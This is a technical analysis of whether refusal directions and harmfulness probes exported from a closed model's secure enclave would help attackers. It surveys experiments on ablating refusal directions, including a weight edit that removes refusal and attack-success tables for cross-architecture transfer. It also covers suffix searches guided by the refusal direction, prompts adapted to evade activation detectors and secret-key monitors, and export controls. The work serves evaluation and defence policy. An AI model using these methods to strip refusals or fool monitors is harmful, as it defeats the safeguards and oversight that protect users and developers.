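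Steering experiments are better evidence than similarity that a vector works. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests on three pairs of models, each made up of a base version, which had only learned to continue text, and the chat version made from it. Counting refusals by stock phrases, the post found that the base versions refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. On Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat version's refusal direction worked unchanged in the base version. Adding it raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and ablating it removed nearly all of them.

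LLaMA 1 7B and its chat version, Vicuna, behaved differently. Directions from either model could cause refusals in the base model, but ablation did not remove the refusals the base model already made. Ablating Vicuna's own direction removed its refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not.

Commenters on the post suggested that the newer pairs did better because their developers had filtered the text used for the base versions and may have mixed in chat examples, leaving less for chat training to change. LLaMA 1's training data, by contrast, predates ChatGPT. If the commenters are right, a direction survives a large change in training less well than the two successes suggest. The low similarity that Reblitz-Richardson found between OLMo-3's directions before and after chat training supports the same conclusion.

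Fine-tunes of a finished chat model are closer to what a customer meets when a product is updated. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, set out to repair such models, whose refusals often weaken even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. In the simplest version of their method, they insert the parent's refusal direction r into the fine-tune's weights:

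W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

This multiplies the component of the layer's output along r by 1 + α. A positive α strengthens refusal, while α = −1 would give the weight edit that removes it.

Chhabra and colleagues compared the parent's refusal direction with the fine-tune's own on a medical version of Llama-2 7B. A gradient-based search for adversarial text succeeded on 31% of requests to the unrepaired model. Inserting the fine-tune's own direction lowered this to 25%, and inserting the parent's lowered it to 4%. Against an attack that manipulates how the model samples its words, the rate fell from 18.4% to 16.4% with the fine-tune's own direction and to 10.8% with the parent's. The parent's direction worked best at the layer where they had found the fine-tune's own direction, since fine-tuning can shift that layer. Someone who adds an old vector to an updated model may therefore have to look for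 a new layer, which isn't necessary when ablating the direction at every layer.

In this experiment, a vector from another model did better than the one computed from the model itself. This weakens the argument that anyone who can read a model's activations has no use for an exported vector. However, the experiment strengthened refusal rather than removing it, and the comparison covers one fine-tune.

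None of these experiments carried a direction from one release of a commercial model to the next. Shnaidman and colleagues come fairly close, because they searched for effective directions in two versions of LLaDA. The best layers and tokens were much the same in both, which suggests that the versions share coordinates, but the search did not include swapping vectors between them.

Xu and Sheng report similarities of 0.47 and 0.50 for two models that other people had altered to stop refusing. Both models come from Llama 3, while the only Llama parents on Xu and Sheng's list are Llama 3.1 models. The drop in similarity may therefore reflect the change of release as well as the alteration, but the vectors are still far more similar than unrelated ones.

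### Fitting a map

To carry a vector between models that don't share coordinates, someone has to fit a map to paired activations. Call the model that supplies the vector the donor and the model that receives it the recipient. If X holds the donor's activations and Y the recipient's, with one column per prompt, then a linear map is the matrix W that minimises

‖WX − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term keeps the entries of W small. An affine map also adds a constant. A rotation is the matrix R that minimises ‖RX − Y‖² under the condition RᵀR = I, so it can turn (or reflect) the donor's space but not stretch it. For the toy models above, the rotation that sends (a, b) to (−b, a) is enough. It sends A's refusal direction, (1, 0), to B's, (0, 1).

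*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) fitted such a map between a single pair of layers. Oozeer and colleagues also used their map to transfer steering interventions. One way to test such a map is to replace an activation in the recipient with its mapped counterpart and measure how much the recipient's predictions change.

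*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports using an affine map to carry a refusal vector from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B, and another map to carry one in the opposite direction. Each transferred vector had the same effect as one computed in the recipient model. GPT-4.1 judged whether the replies were harmless. Each point in the comparison averages only 15 replies, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. The experimenters also steered both models beforehand to find suitable layers, which an attacker could do only with editing access to both.

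*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) expresses each model's directions relative to a shared set of anchors instead of using the direct map. A refusal direction reconstructed this way steered Mistral, a model that had not contributed to it. Mistral drafted a campaign that mocked overweight people when steered one way along the direction, and refused to when steered the other way.

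These results are weaker evidence about exported vectors than they appear to be. A refusal direction is a difference between two averages, and a linear map turns averages into averages. If W fits the paired activations well on both harmful and harmless prompts, then

W(μ_donor − ν_donor) ≈ μ_recipient − ν_recipient

and the map returns something close to the recipient's own refusal direction. But anyone who holds those paired activations can compute the right-hand side directly, by averaging the recipient's activations and subtracting. They need neither the donor's vector nor the map.

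The exported vector becomes useful if the attacker fits the map on other prompts. For example, a service might return activations but ban users who send harmful requests. The attacker could record activations on harmless requests only and take the refusal direction from the donor. Fitting the map this way is harder, because a map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has about 17 million entries, and a few hundred prompts determine only how it treats the directions along which their activations vary. If activations on harmless requests hardly vary along the donor's refusal direction, the data don't determine where the map should send it.

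### Between architectures

The most demanding transfer experiment is in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (September 2026), where Bosco and Srinivasan carried refusal directions between models that process text differently. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B are transformers, with attention in every layer. Falcon-Mamba-7B and Falcon3-Mamba-7B are state-space models, which have no attention and instead keep a running summary that they update at each token. Bosco and Srinivasan also tested RWKV-6, which uses a different kind of running summary, and Zamba2-7B, which combines a state-space model with attention.

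A flexible map can reproduce the recipient's own refusal direction, so they used rotations to test whether the models share a representation. They trained a probe on Llama to recognise harmful prompts, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's space and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The rotated probe reached 1.00, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba. When they left the hardest category of prompts out of training and tested on it, the rotated probe reached 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe 0.78.

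As a control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, combining the donor's activation on one prompt with the recipient's activation on another. The AUROC fell to 0.33, and the toy models help explain how it can be worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. If every harmful prompt in A were paired with a harmless one in B and vice versa, the best map would send A's refusal direction to the opposite of B's. A random shuffle produces a mixture of right and wrong pairings, so the result can fall above or below 0.5. The control means that an attacker with leaked activations from a closed model could not fit a map without also knowing which prompt produced each activation.

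Bosco and Srinivasan then removed directions from the recipient models and measured how many harmful requests the models answered. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The experimenters put both the transferred and the random directions through a linear map, then removed from the random ones any component along the recipient's refusal direction.

| Donor and recipient | No edit | Recipient's own direction removed | Transferred direction removed | Random direction removed |
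|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama | 2.5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama | 2.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 |

The transferred direction beat the random one by at least 25 percentage points in every row, which is strong evidence that it affects refusal specifically. A rotation did at least as well as the linear map on the two pairs tested with both, raising Falcon-Mamba's success rate to 44.0% with Llama as the donor and 45.0% with Mistral.

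The comparison with the recipient's own direction is less informative. If Falcon-Mamba's direction removes more of Llama's refusals than Llama's own does, Llama's own direction was probably not the best available. The direction that Arditi and colleagues selected for the slightly older Llama-3 8B worked on far more requests, though from a different set. The judge may also overcount the ablations' successes. Two people who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with nearly 95% of them, but its mistakes were safe replies counted as successful attacks.

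The effect was less consistent in the other architectures. Removing a direction mapped from Llama by a rotation raised the success rate on RWKV-6 from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction raised it to 32.3%. On Zamba2, editing the output of the state-space layers raised the rate from 8.9% to 93.3%, while editing the attention layers raised it only to 16.7%.

It also mattered where the direction was read. Bosco and Srinivasan read theirs from the update that a layer is about to add to the residual stream. Directions they read from the residual stream itself, as Arditi and colleagues did, mostly made the text incoherent when amplified, and one taken from a transformer's residual stream did not control refusals in Falcon-Mamba. A refusal direction exported in the usual form may therefore transfer poorly to a different architecture, even if a good map exists.

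One of their experiments measures how much a donor's direction helps someone who can already read the recipient's activations. They gave two methods the same number of labelled prompts on the recipient, between 4 and 64. One method used these prompts to carry over the donor's direction, and the other used them to compute a direction from the recipient alone. They then tested both on a kind of harm absent from the labelled prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the transferred direction detected 74.2% of the harmful prompts, and the direction computed from the recipient alone detected 62.8%. The advantage disappeared for kinds of harm that the labels covered. An attacker who can read activations freely could easily close most of the gap by labelling a wider range of prompts.

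### Concept recipes and layer maps

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, January 2026) proposes a way to transfer a refusal direction without using harmful prompts on the recipient model. The method computes directions for the same 20 concepts, such as mathematics, politeness and legal jargon, in both models. It then writes the donor's refusal direction as a weighted mixture of the donor's concept directions and applies the same weights to the recipient's. For example, if the donor represents two concepts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), a refusal direction of (2, 1) is twice the first concept plus the second. If the recipient represents those concepts as (0, 1) and (−1, 0), its reconstructed refusal direction is 2 · (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 2).

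Cristofano tested eight pairs of models, most of them from the Qwen3-VL and Ministral families. The recipients refused 92 to 99% of harmful requests before the edit and 0 to 14% after it, and their school mathematics scores fell by at most 1.2 points. On one pair, the method lowered refusals by 81 points, compared with 2.1 points for a random direction and none for a recipe for mathematics. Shuffling the match between the two models' layers reduced the drop to 5.6 points. The edit also avoided the directions that the recipient's weights use most heavily. Without that precaution, refusals fell slightly further but the mathematics score fell by 24 points.

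The paper's list of concepts casts doubt on whether the method works with harmless prompts alone, which matters because an exported direction would be more valuable if it did. The list includes "Deception/Malicious", which contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, and "Fulfillment", which contrasts compliance with refusal. Computing those directions in the recipient is very close to computing its refusal direction in the ordinary way. Repeating the experiment without the concepts related to refusal would show how much the donor's recipe contributes.

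The paper also has smaller problems. It reports sampling 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which contains 100, and describes its "GPT-OSS-20B" as an anonymised internal model, although OpenAI has published a model of that name. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its striking success rates need confirmation.

A refusal direction can also leave an enclave in another form. Each recipe has only 20 numbers per layer, and a table showing how strongly refusal overlaps with 20 named concepts might be enough to estimate those numbers.

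Most earlier methods handle differences in the number of layers by pairing each layer with a single counterpart at a similar relative depth. In October 2026, Sudakov and colleagues instead used a small trained network that builds each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all layers of the other, with weights that depend on the prompt. They fitted it for 42 ordered pairs of seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned maps kept the layers roughly in order, but each layer corresponded to several neighbouring layers in the other model. Restricting each layer to one counterpart made the matches worse on every measure.

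They trained the maps on about a thousand ordinary conversations, without collecting harmful requests. This is closer than Cristofano's experiment to what an attacker could do with recordings of only harmless prompts. They report that a hallucination probe and a steering intervention transferred better with their maps than with earlier ones. The probe or vector belongs to one model, and the user maps a second model's activations into the first model's space. The user therefore has to read the second model's activations every time it runs, as well as while fitting the map.

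The table below lists the access each method needs. An attacker who receives an exported vector does not have to meet the requirements in the left column, unless the method also needs the donor's activations to build the map.

| Method | Access to the donor | Access to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the vector unchanged | Reading activations, to compute the vector | Editing activations |
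| Linear map or rotation | Reading activations on shared prompts | Reading activations on the same prompts, then editing |
| Concept recipe | Reading activations on concept prompts and harmful requests | Reading activations on concept prompts, then editing the weights |
| Many-to-many layer map | Reading activations from all layers on shared prompts | Reading all layers on the same prompts and again in use, then editing |

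### Three cases involving a closed model

These experimenters all had full access to both the donor and the recipient model, and nearly all of the models have public weights. No experiment used a closed commercial model as donor or recipient. It is therefore unknown whether the refusal directions of leading closed models resemble those of open ones up to a rotation, or whether maps that work between models of a few billion parameters would also work between much larger ones. Outsiders also seldom know whether a developer built a new release from the previous one's weights. The three cases below are based on reasoning from open models.

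An attacker who has the weights of an open relative of the closed model, such as a smaller model from the same company, can compute the relative's refusal direction with a few hundred prompts. A direction exported from the closed model therefore adds little to an attack on the relative. It may still help somewhat, because in two of the experiments above, vectors from other models worked better than the recipient's own direction. But using it would normally require a map between the two models' activation spaces, and fitting that map requires the closed model's activations.

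The export matters more if the closed model's successor runs behind a steering interface that accepts vectors, because an attacker who saved the old vector can upload it without reading any activations. The results for fine-tunes suggest that the vector would often keep much of its effect if the developer made the successor by further training the same checkpoint. If the successor was trained from scratch, the old vector should do no better than a random one, and the interface will reject it if the new model's activations have a different length. The attacker doesn't need to know how the successor was trained, since a few harmful requests with the old vector applied would show whether it still works. An exported direction may therefore remain useful for as long as the developer keeps building on the same weights, which could be well after the original model is retired.

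An attacker might also apply a direction from an open model to the closed one, which requires no export. This has a good chance of working if the closed model is a fine-tune of that open model, because the two share a starting checkpoint. In that case, withholding the closed model's direction protects little. An exported direction would also help an attacker identify the parent model. Xu and Sheng developed their vectors to trace a model's ancestry, and in their test the vectors matched all 76 derived models to the right family.

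If the closed model has no open parent, the copied direction should act like a random vector. When Bosco and Srinivasan removed random directions from Llama-3.1-8B, it answered at most 8% of harmful requests. To carry the direction over, the attacker would need a map between the two models' activations, which requires the closed model's activations on known prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan note that an outsider who can only send prompts to a deployed model doesn't have these. An outsider who did could usually compute the closed model's refusal direction without the open model.

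An enclave could accidentally remove this obstacle by exporting a map between an open model and the closed one, or the paired activations used to fit it. A researcher studying whether models share concepts might request either. At two bytes per number, a map with 4,096 coordinates on each side takes up about 34 MB, far less than the weights. Someone with the map could compute directions on the open model and carry them over to the closed one, possibly including the refusal direction that the enclave had declined to release.

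## Whether a direction helps someone who can only send prompts

Most users of a closed model can only send text, so they can't apply a refusal direction to its activations. An exported direction could still help them if they could use it to work out what to write. This is plausible because text also changes activations, and some texts that defeat refusals do so partly by lowering the component along the refusal direction.

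### Suffixes that suppress the refusal direction

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that is added to the end of a harmful request to make a model answer it. Arditi and colleagues examined one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B, a small open chat model. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, activations for the instructions alone had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The similarity stayed high with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

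Arditi and colleagues traced part of the change to attention. Each attention step consists of several heads that independently gather information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix in place, they drew more on the suffix and contributed less to the refusal direction. The random suffixes rule out extra length as the cause, but the analysis covers only one suffix on one model, and the researchers do not claim a full explanation.

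### Which suffixes transfer

In a much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why a suffix made for one request sometimes works on others. On each of four open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 trials per model. Llama-3 70B judged the replies and agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time on a sample.

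For each trial they measured three quantities. The starting component is r · x, where r is the refusal direction and x the activation for the request alone. The push is the amount by which the suffix lowers that component:

push = r · x − r · x(with suffix)

The sideways shift is the distance that the suffix moves the activation at right angles to r. Suppose r is (1, 0), the request alone gives the activation (5, 2), and the request with the suffix gives (1, 5). The starting component is then 5, the push is 4, and the sideways shift is 3.

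Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each quantity changes the odds of success when the others are at their average. The table gives the coefficient for a one-standard-deviation increase in each quantity, with an asterisk if it differs reliably from zero. The last column shows how much of the variation in success the measured quantities explain.

| Suffixes made on → tried on | Starting component | Push | Sideways shift | Variation explained |
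|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B → same model | −1.29* | 3.05* | 0.29* | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B → same model | −4.85* | 3.45* | −0.78* | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B → same model | −1.38* | 3.61* | −0.28* | 59% |
| Llama-3.2 1B → same model | −0.18 | 1.06* | 0.53* | 19% |
| Llama-3.2 1B → Qwen2.5 3B | −1.26* | 1.34* | 0.53* | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B → Llama-3.2 1B | −1.64 | −0.99 | 1.59 | 4% |

With a coefficient of b, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplies the odds of success by eᵇ. On Qwen, that factor is about 21, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 18%. On Llama-3.2, the same increase would raise a 1% chance only to about 3%. Similarity in meaning between two requests, by contrast, explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

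The signs in the first two columns fit the threshold account of refusal, under which a suffix should be more likely to work when it has more push and less likely to work when the starting component is higher.

Suffixes from Llama-3.2, the harder model to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama-3.2. So few of Qwen's suffixes succeeded there that no predictor in the regression was reliable. Someone who practises on an open model and then attacks a better-defended closed one is probably closer to the case of transfer from Qwen to Llama-3.2.

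These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also used the refusal direction to guide the search for suffixes on Llama-3.2. With the best of the six weightings they tried, the average success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% (from 552 to 855 successes in 40,000 trials). The two heaviest weightings did worse than no guidance. The comparison comes close to measuring the added risk, because both searches had full access to the model and only one used the direction. An attacker who kept only the best suffixes might gain more than the average of 0.76 percentage points.

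Guiding the search instead towards shifts at right angles to the refusal direction raised success from 1.45% to 2.65%, on a smaller sample of 2,000 trials. In a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly any large shift is almost at right angles to that direction, so an attacker would hardly need to know the direction to get this second gain.

### What the vector leaves out

All these measurements require the model's activations. A refusal direction r tells an attacker which internal change to aim for, but to find out whether a text t causes that change they must compute

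score(t) = r · x(t)

where x(t) is the activation that the text produces. The exported file contains r. Only the running model can supply x(t), and a chat service doesn't return it.

Someone who has r without the model cannot calculate the gradient of the score with respect to the input either. That gradient is Jᵀr, where J describes how small changes in the input change the activation, and J depends on the model's weights as well as the text.

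Someone who can only send prompts can already tell from the reply whether the model refused. Automated attacks can work from replies alone, as the earlier results on Qwen showed. A score along the refusal direction could add finer feedback by showing when a refused prompt came close to working. But if a service returned the activations needed for that score, its users could also compute their own refusal direction.

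### Reproducing a vector's effect with text

Someone with full access to a model might find a text that others can then use in their prompts. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) tested whether a suffix can reproduce the effect of a steering vector, using small open models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. Akar needed the model's activations and gradients to find the suffix, but anyone who can send prompts can use it.

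For a vector that makes a model answer in German, suffixes produced German replies to 87 to 100% of English prompts, depending on the model. Suffixes did worse for a vector that suppresses refusal, and the result depended heavily on the scoring. On Gemma-2 2B, 91% of replies avoided the usual refusal phrases, but HarmBench's classifier counted only 27% as harmful answers. Adding the vector directly to the activations at the corresponding tokens reached 50% on the same classifier, so the suffixes had little more than half the vector's effect.

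Akar also ran an ordinary suffix search without the vector, using the same 22 harmful requests and the same number of steps. On Gemma, the search aimed at the vector's effect got six harmful answers and the ordinary search got three. On Qwen3 1.7B, the counts were nine and eleven. In total, 15 of 44 attempts succeeded with the vector and 14 of 44 without it. This small test is no evidence that the vector helps an attacker who already has gradients.

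Akar then made suffixes that were each meant to work on many requests and tried them on related models. Their success rates fell to between 0 and 10% on other Gemma and Llama models, about the same as for the thesis's four main models with no suffix. They transferred better within the Qwen family, with success rates of 9 to 40%. A suffix made on one model is therefore unreliable against another, even when the same company built both.

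Part of the limitation comes from having to use real tokens. When Akar let the search use arbitrary numbers in place of tokens, the share of German replies on Gemma rose from 53% to 97% at the same steering strength. Replacing those numbers with the nearest real tokens produced no German. Some internal changes that a vector can make may therefore be very hard to produce with a typed prompt. Akar also found suffixes that brought the activations close to the desired ones but still failed to get past a refusal.

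### Searching on an open substitute

An attacker without access to the closed model's activations can search for attack text on an open model and hope that it transfers. Several effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way, but Arditi and colleagues say it is unclear how well prompts optimised on open models transfer to closed ones. In their comparison, suffixes optimised on other open models succeeded on 37 to 48% of requests to the Qwen models, a lower rate than the attack that used prompts alone. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that attack generators trained against particular open models did not seem to transfer easily to arbitrary frontier models.

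The attacker can compute a refusal direction on the substitute model, so an exported direction helps only if it guides the search better than the substitute's own. No published experiment isolates this effect. Ball and colleagues and Akar both used each model's own direction. A suitable test would search on the same substitute with no direction, with the substitute's direction and with the closed model's direction, then compare how the resulting prompts perform on the closed model.

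For geometric reasons, any improvement would probably be small in most cases. If the substitute and the closed model come from separate training runs, the exported vector is about as good a guide as a random one unless the attacker has a way to map directions from the closed model to the substitute.

If the closed model is a fine-tune of the substitute, the vector fits the substitute, but the substitute's own direction is already a good approximation. Suppose the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, which is within the range Xu and Sheng measured for fine-tunes. A shift of length 5 along the substitute's direction then moves the activation by 0.8 × 5 = 4 along the closed model's direction. Using the closed model's exact direction would raise this to 5, a quarter more. Guidance from a model's own direction added less than one percentage point on Llama-3.2, so a modest correction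 to that guidance seems unlikely to matter much. This is an estimate, because the best direction for removing refusals may not be the best one for finding texts.

### Harmfulness probes

The case for releasing a harmfulness direction is weaker, because the same direction may be part of a provider's safeguards. A model's representation of harmfulness survives many jailbreaks, so the provider can use it to detect them. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed this representation, in contrast to their own finding about the refusal direction. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) finds that safety-relevant activations can persist when an attack succeeds, and uses them to build a detector. The detector needs access to activations, which a provider has, and only one run of the model.

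*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse probes in Google's public versions of Gemini. In its tests, probes for offensive hacking requests were less accurate when real traffic differed from the training examples, for instance in very long prompts. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy with little computation. This pairing also limits the damage if the probe leaks, since an attacker can learn nothing about the classifier's decisions from the probe's parameters.

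Some defences depend on keeping the direction secret. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) describes a monitor whose designer picks a random direction as a secret key and aligns the model's representations of harmful behaviour with it. While the model runs, the monitor measures how closely the activations match the key. The attackers in the paper don't have the key and must practise on a substitute model with a substitute detector. Exporting the direction would give them the key. An ordinary harmfulness probe is less of a secret, because anyone who can read the model's activations can train a similar one.

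### Prompts adapted to a detector

Attackers with full access to a detector can often weaken it, though results vary widely. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes on Llama and Mistral against several kinds of adapted attack. The Llama probe caught every attack of two kinds, but only 65% of the variants chosen for their low probe scores, and 30% of those variants succeeded. The Mistral probe, built for one type of attack, caught none of the adapted versions. In another test, the Llama probe flagged every attack but also every harmless prompt, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

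Bosco and Srinivasan tested a defence in which a detector checks each prompt and, if it flags the prompt as harmful, strengthens the refusal direction while the model replies. On the state-space model Falcon-Mamba, the detector flagged all 100 prompts that they had adapted to the defence. The attack succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.0% on the undefended model.

The defence held up less well on Mistral 7B, a transformer. Prompts optimised without regard to the defence succeeded 3.7% of the time, but prompts adapted to its refusal direction, layers and strength succeeded 15.3% of the time. Each rate is based on 300 prompts and was scored by a safety classifier from a different model family. The adapted prompts also lowered the detector's scores, although they had been optimised against the steering rather than the detector. With the steering permanently on, the adapted prompts succeeded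 only 2.3% of the time, but the model refused 69% of harmless requests that sounded alarming.

The 11.6-point increase on Mistral shows that internal knowledge of a defence can make adversarial text more effective. It doesn't show how much the direction would help someone who can only send prompts, because the experimenters also knew the layers and strength and computed gradients through the defended model.

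The difference between the two models also doesn't prove that state-space models are safer, because the detector's design and calibration strongly affected the results. A simpler version of the Falcon-Mamba detector, which averaged its scores over all tokens, flagged every harmful prompt before adaptation and none afterwards, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. Giving more weight to the most suspicious tokens restored detection to 100% with false alarms held at 1%, and a new attack aimed at this improved version failed. Resetting the averaging detector's threshold to allow 1% false alarms also caught all the adapted prompts.

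A detector can also fail against an attacker who has not studied it. On RWKV-6, a detector flagged 100% of harmful prompts without a jailbreak, but none when the experimenters used a published jailbreak template that they had not adapted to the detector. A detector carried over from Llama missed the same prompts. Publishing that detector's parameters would not have made this attack more successful.

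A probe's parameters have the same drawback as a refusal direction for someone who can only send prompts, because the probe's score depends on activations that the user can't see. The user may learn more from how the provider responds. If the provider visibly blocks a prompt, the user knows that something flagged it. If the provider displayed the probe's score, the user would get graded feedback, which the parameters alone can't provide.

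The parameters are more useful to someone with an open parent of the closed model, who can use the parent to estimate how the deployed probe would score a prompt before sending it. That person could also train their own probe on the parent, but the exported one would reveal which signals the provider's detector relies on and, if the file includes the threshold, the score at which it flags a prompt. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of probe against a closed model, so the advantage of the provider's version remains unmeasured.

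## Deciding which directions may leave an enclave

Enclave operators have little precedent for deciding whether to release a refusal direction or a probe. The best-documented trial on a closed model released replies and scores, and designs that would let outsiders read and edit activations are still largely proposals.

### What the trials released

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, had tested its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the tests "double-blind" because the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts. Hiding the prompts keeps a developer from training on them, even by accident. AVERI's prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and similar subjects,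 and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The institute used its own private prompts.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two sides could trust the machine without trusting each other. The manufacturer burns a secret into the processor. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it is running and signs it with a key derived from that secret. Both sides check that the hash matches the one they expect before they send in the weights and prompts. Each side must also approve the other's code before it runs. Either side may redact parts of its code, but the redacted parts can call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network.

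The diagram in *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, shows aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, and the text adds that AVERI staff decrypted and judged the model's outputs. Google could not see those outputs, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the exchange. *Double Blind Evals* reports no steering, exported vectors or recording of activations. It mentions activation probing and steering only as reasons why some evaluators ask for the weights, which developers tend to give only to evaluators they know well.

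These rules prevent code from secretly sending data out, but they don't help when an output that both sides approved later proves dangerous. In the trial, the two sides approved the computation before they knew its result, which keeps a developer from suppressing a bad benchmark score after seeing it. But reviewers have to test a vector after it is computed, because neither its label nor its angle to a known refusal direction reliably predicts what it does. Exporting a vector therefore requires a second approval after the computation.

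The protection also had gaps. Google could not run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google would inspect some of the code. Google's own service verified the processor's signed report. An evaluator who steered a model under this arrangement would have to rely partly on Google's assurance that the software applied the vector correctly.

An earlier trial, in 2024, involved OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. It used the old model GPT-2 and a collection of biology questions, both public. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation itself took under two hours and that each party could approve or deny every computation. Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles, ahead of the cost of computing.

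### Designs that expose activations

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "glass-box" enclave, in which evaluators could examine a model's internal signals without seeing its parameters. A standard interface would provide the signals, and a controlled export channel would limit how much of the model anyone could extract. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

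Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes it, but this is a vendor's account, written on behalf of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. Evaluators could record activations, steer the model and compute gradients with respect to the input, while other controls would restrict and monitor what they export.

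Pour Demain tried part of this on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. Running the model in an enclave slowed ordinary text generation by 6.7%. Attaching the tool for recording activations raised the slowdown to 33.4%, mostly because the tool makes the processors take their instructions one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt each exchange. McCann-Sayles and Verma say Pour Demain also demonstrated the access controls, but they give no results for them. The trial shows that activation research in an enclave is fast enough to be practical, even for a very large model. Because GLM-5.1's weights are public, the trial doesn't show whether the export controls would satisfy the developer of a closed model.

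The recording tool currently works only with the residual stream, according to *vLLM-Lens*, the post that introduced it. That is enough to compute and apply an ordinary refusal direction, but would not be enough for the directions that Bosco and Srinivasan read from a layer's update before it was added to the residual stream.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses general controls on exports, including releasing results according to a person's role and limiting bandwidth. RUSI lists seven security risks of outside access, among them safety bypass and access that stays active after the authorised period. An exported refusal direction combines these two risks, because it may help someone bypass refusals long after the researcher's account has expired.

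Most of these designs go beyond what developers do now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

### Forms of release

A researcher can let others check a result about a vector without publishing all its coordinates. The table compares six forms of release.

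| Form of release | What another researcher can verify | What an attacker can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | Its coordinates and, with access to the model, its effects | The whole vector |
| Compressed vector | The same, with some error | A close approximation |
| Scores on test prompts | A probe's accuracy and false alarms | Which wordings score low, and the direction itself if the activations are known |
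| Similarities to other vectors | Claims about geometry | Part of the direction, if the other vectors are known |
| Aggregate results | The size of an effect, if the enclave certifies the run | Little beyond the fact that the method works |
| Named handle for a vector kept inside | The vector's effects on new prompts | Harmful answers while access lasts, and the vector itself if the service also returns activations |

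A compressed vector shows why a limit on file size is weak protection. Suppose a direction g has d = 8,192 coordinates drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve centred on zero), and someone keeps only their signs. Each sign takes one bit, so the file shrinks from 16 KB to 1 KB. The cosine similarity between g and the vector of signs is

(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) / (√d · ‖g‖)

If the coordinates have standard deviation σ, their average size is σ√(2/π), so the sum is about dσ√(2/π). The length ‖g‖ is about σ√d. Dividing gives

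dσ√(2/π) / (√d · σ√d) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

The compressed file is therefore about as close to the original as many fine-tuned models' refusal directions are to those of their parent models. If an activation lies along the true direction, ablating with the signs leaves about 36% of it.

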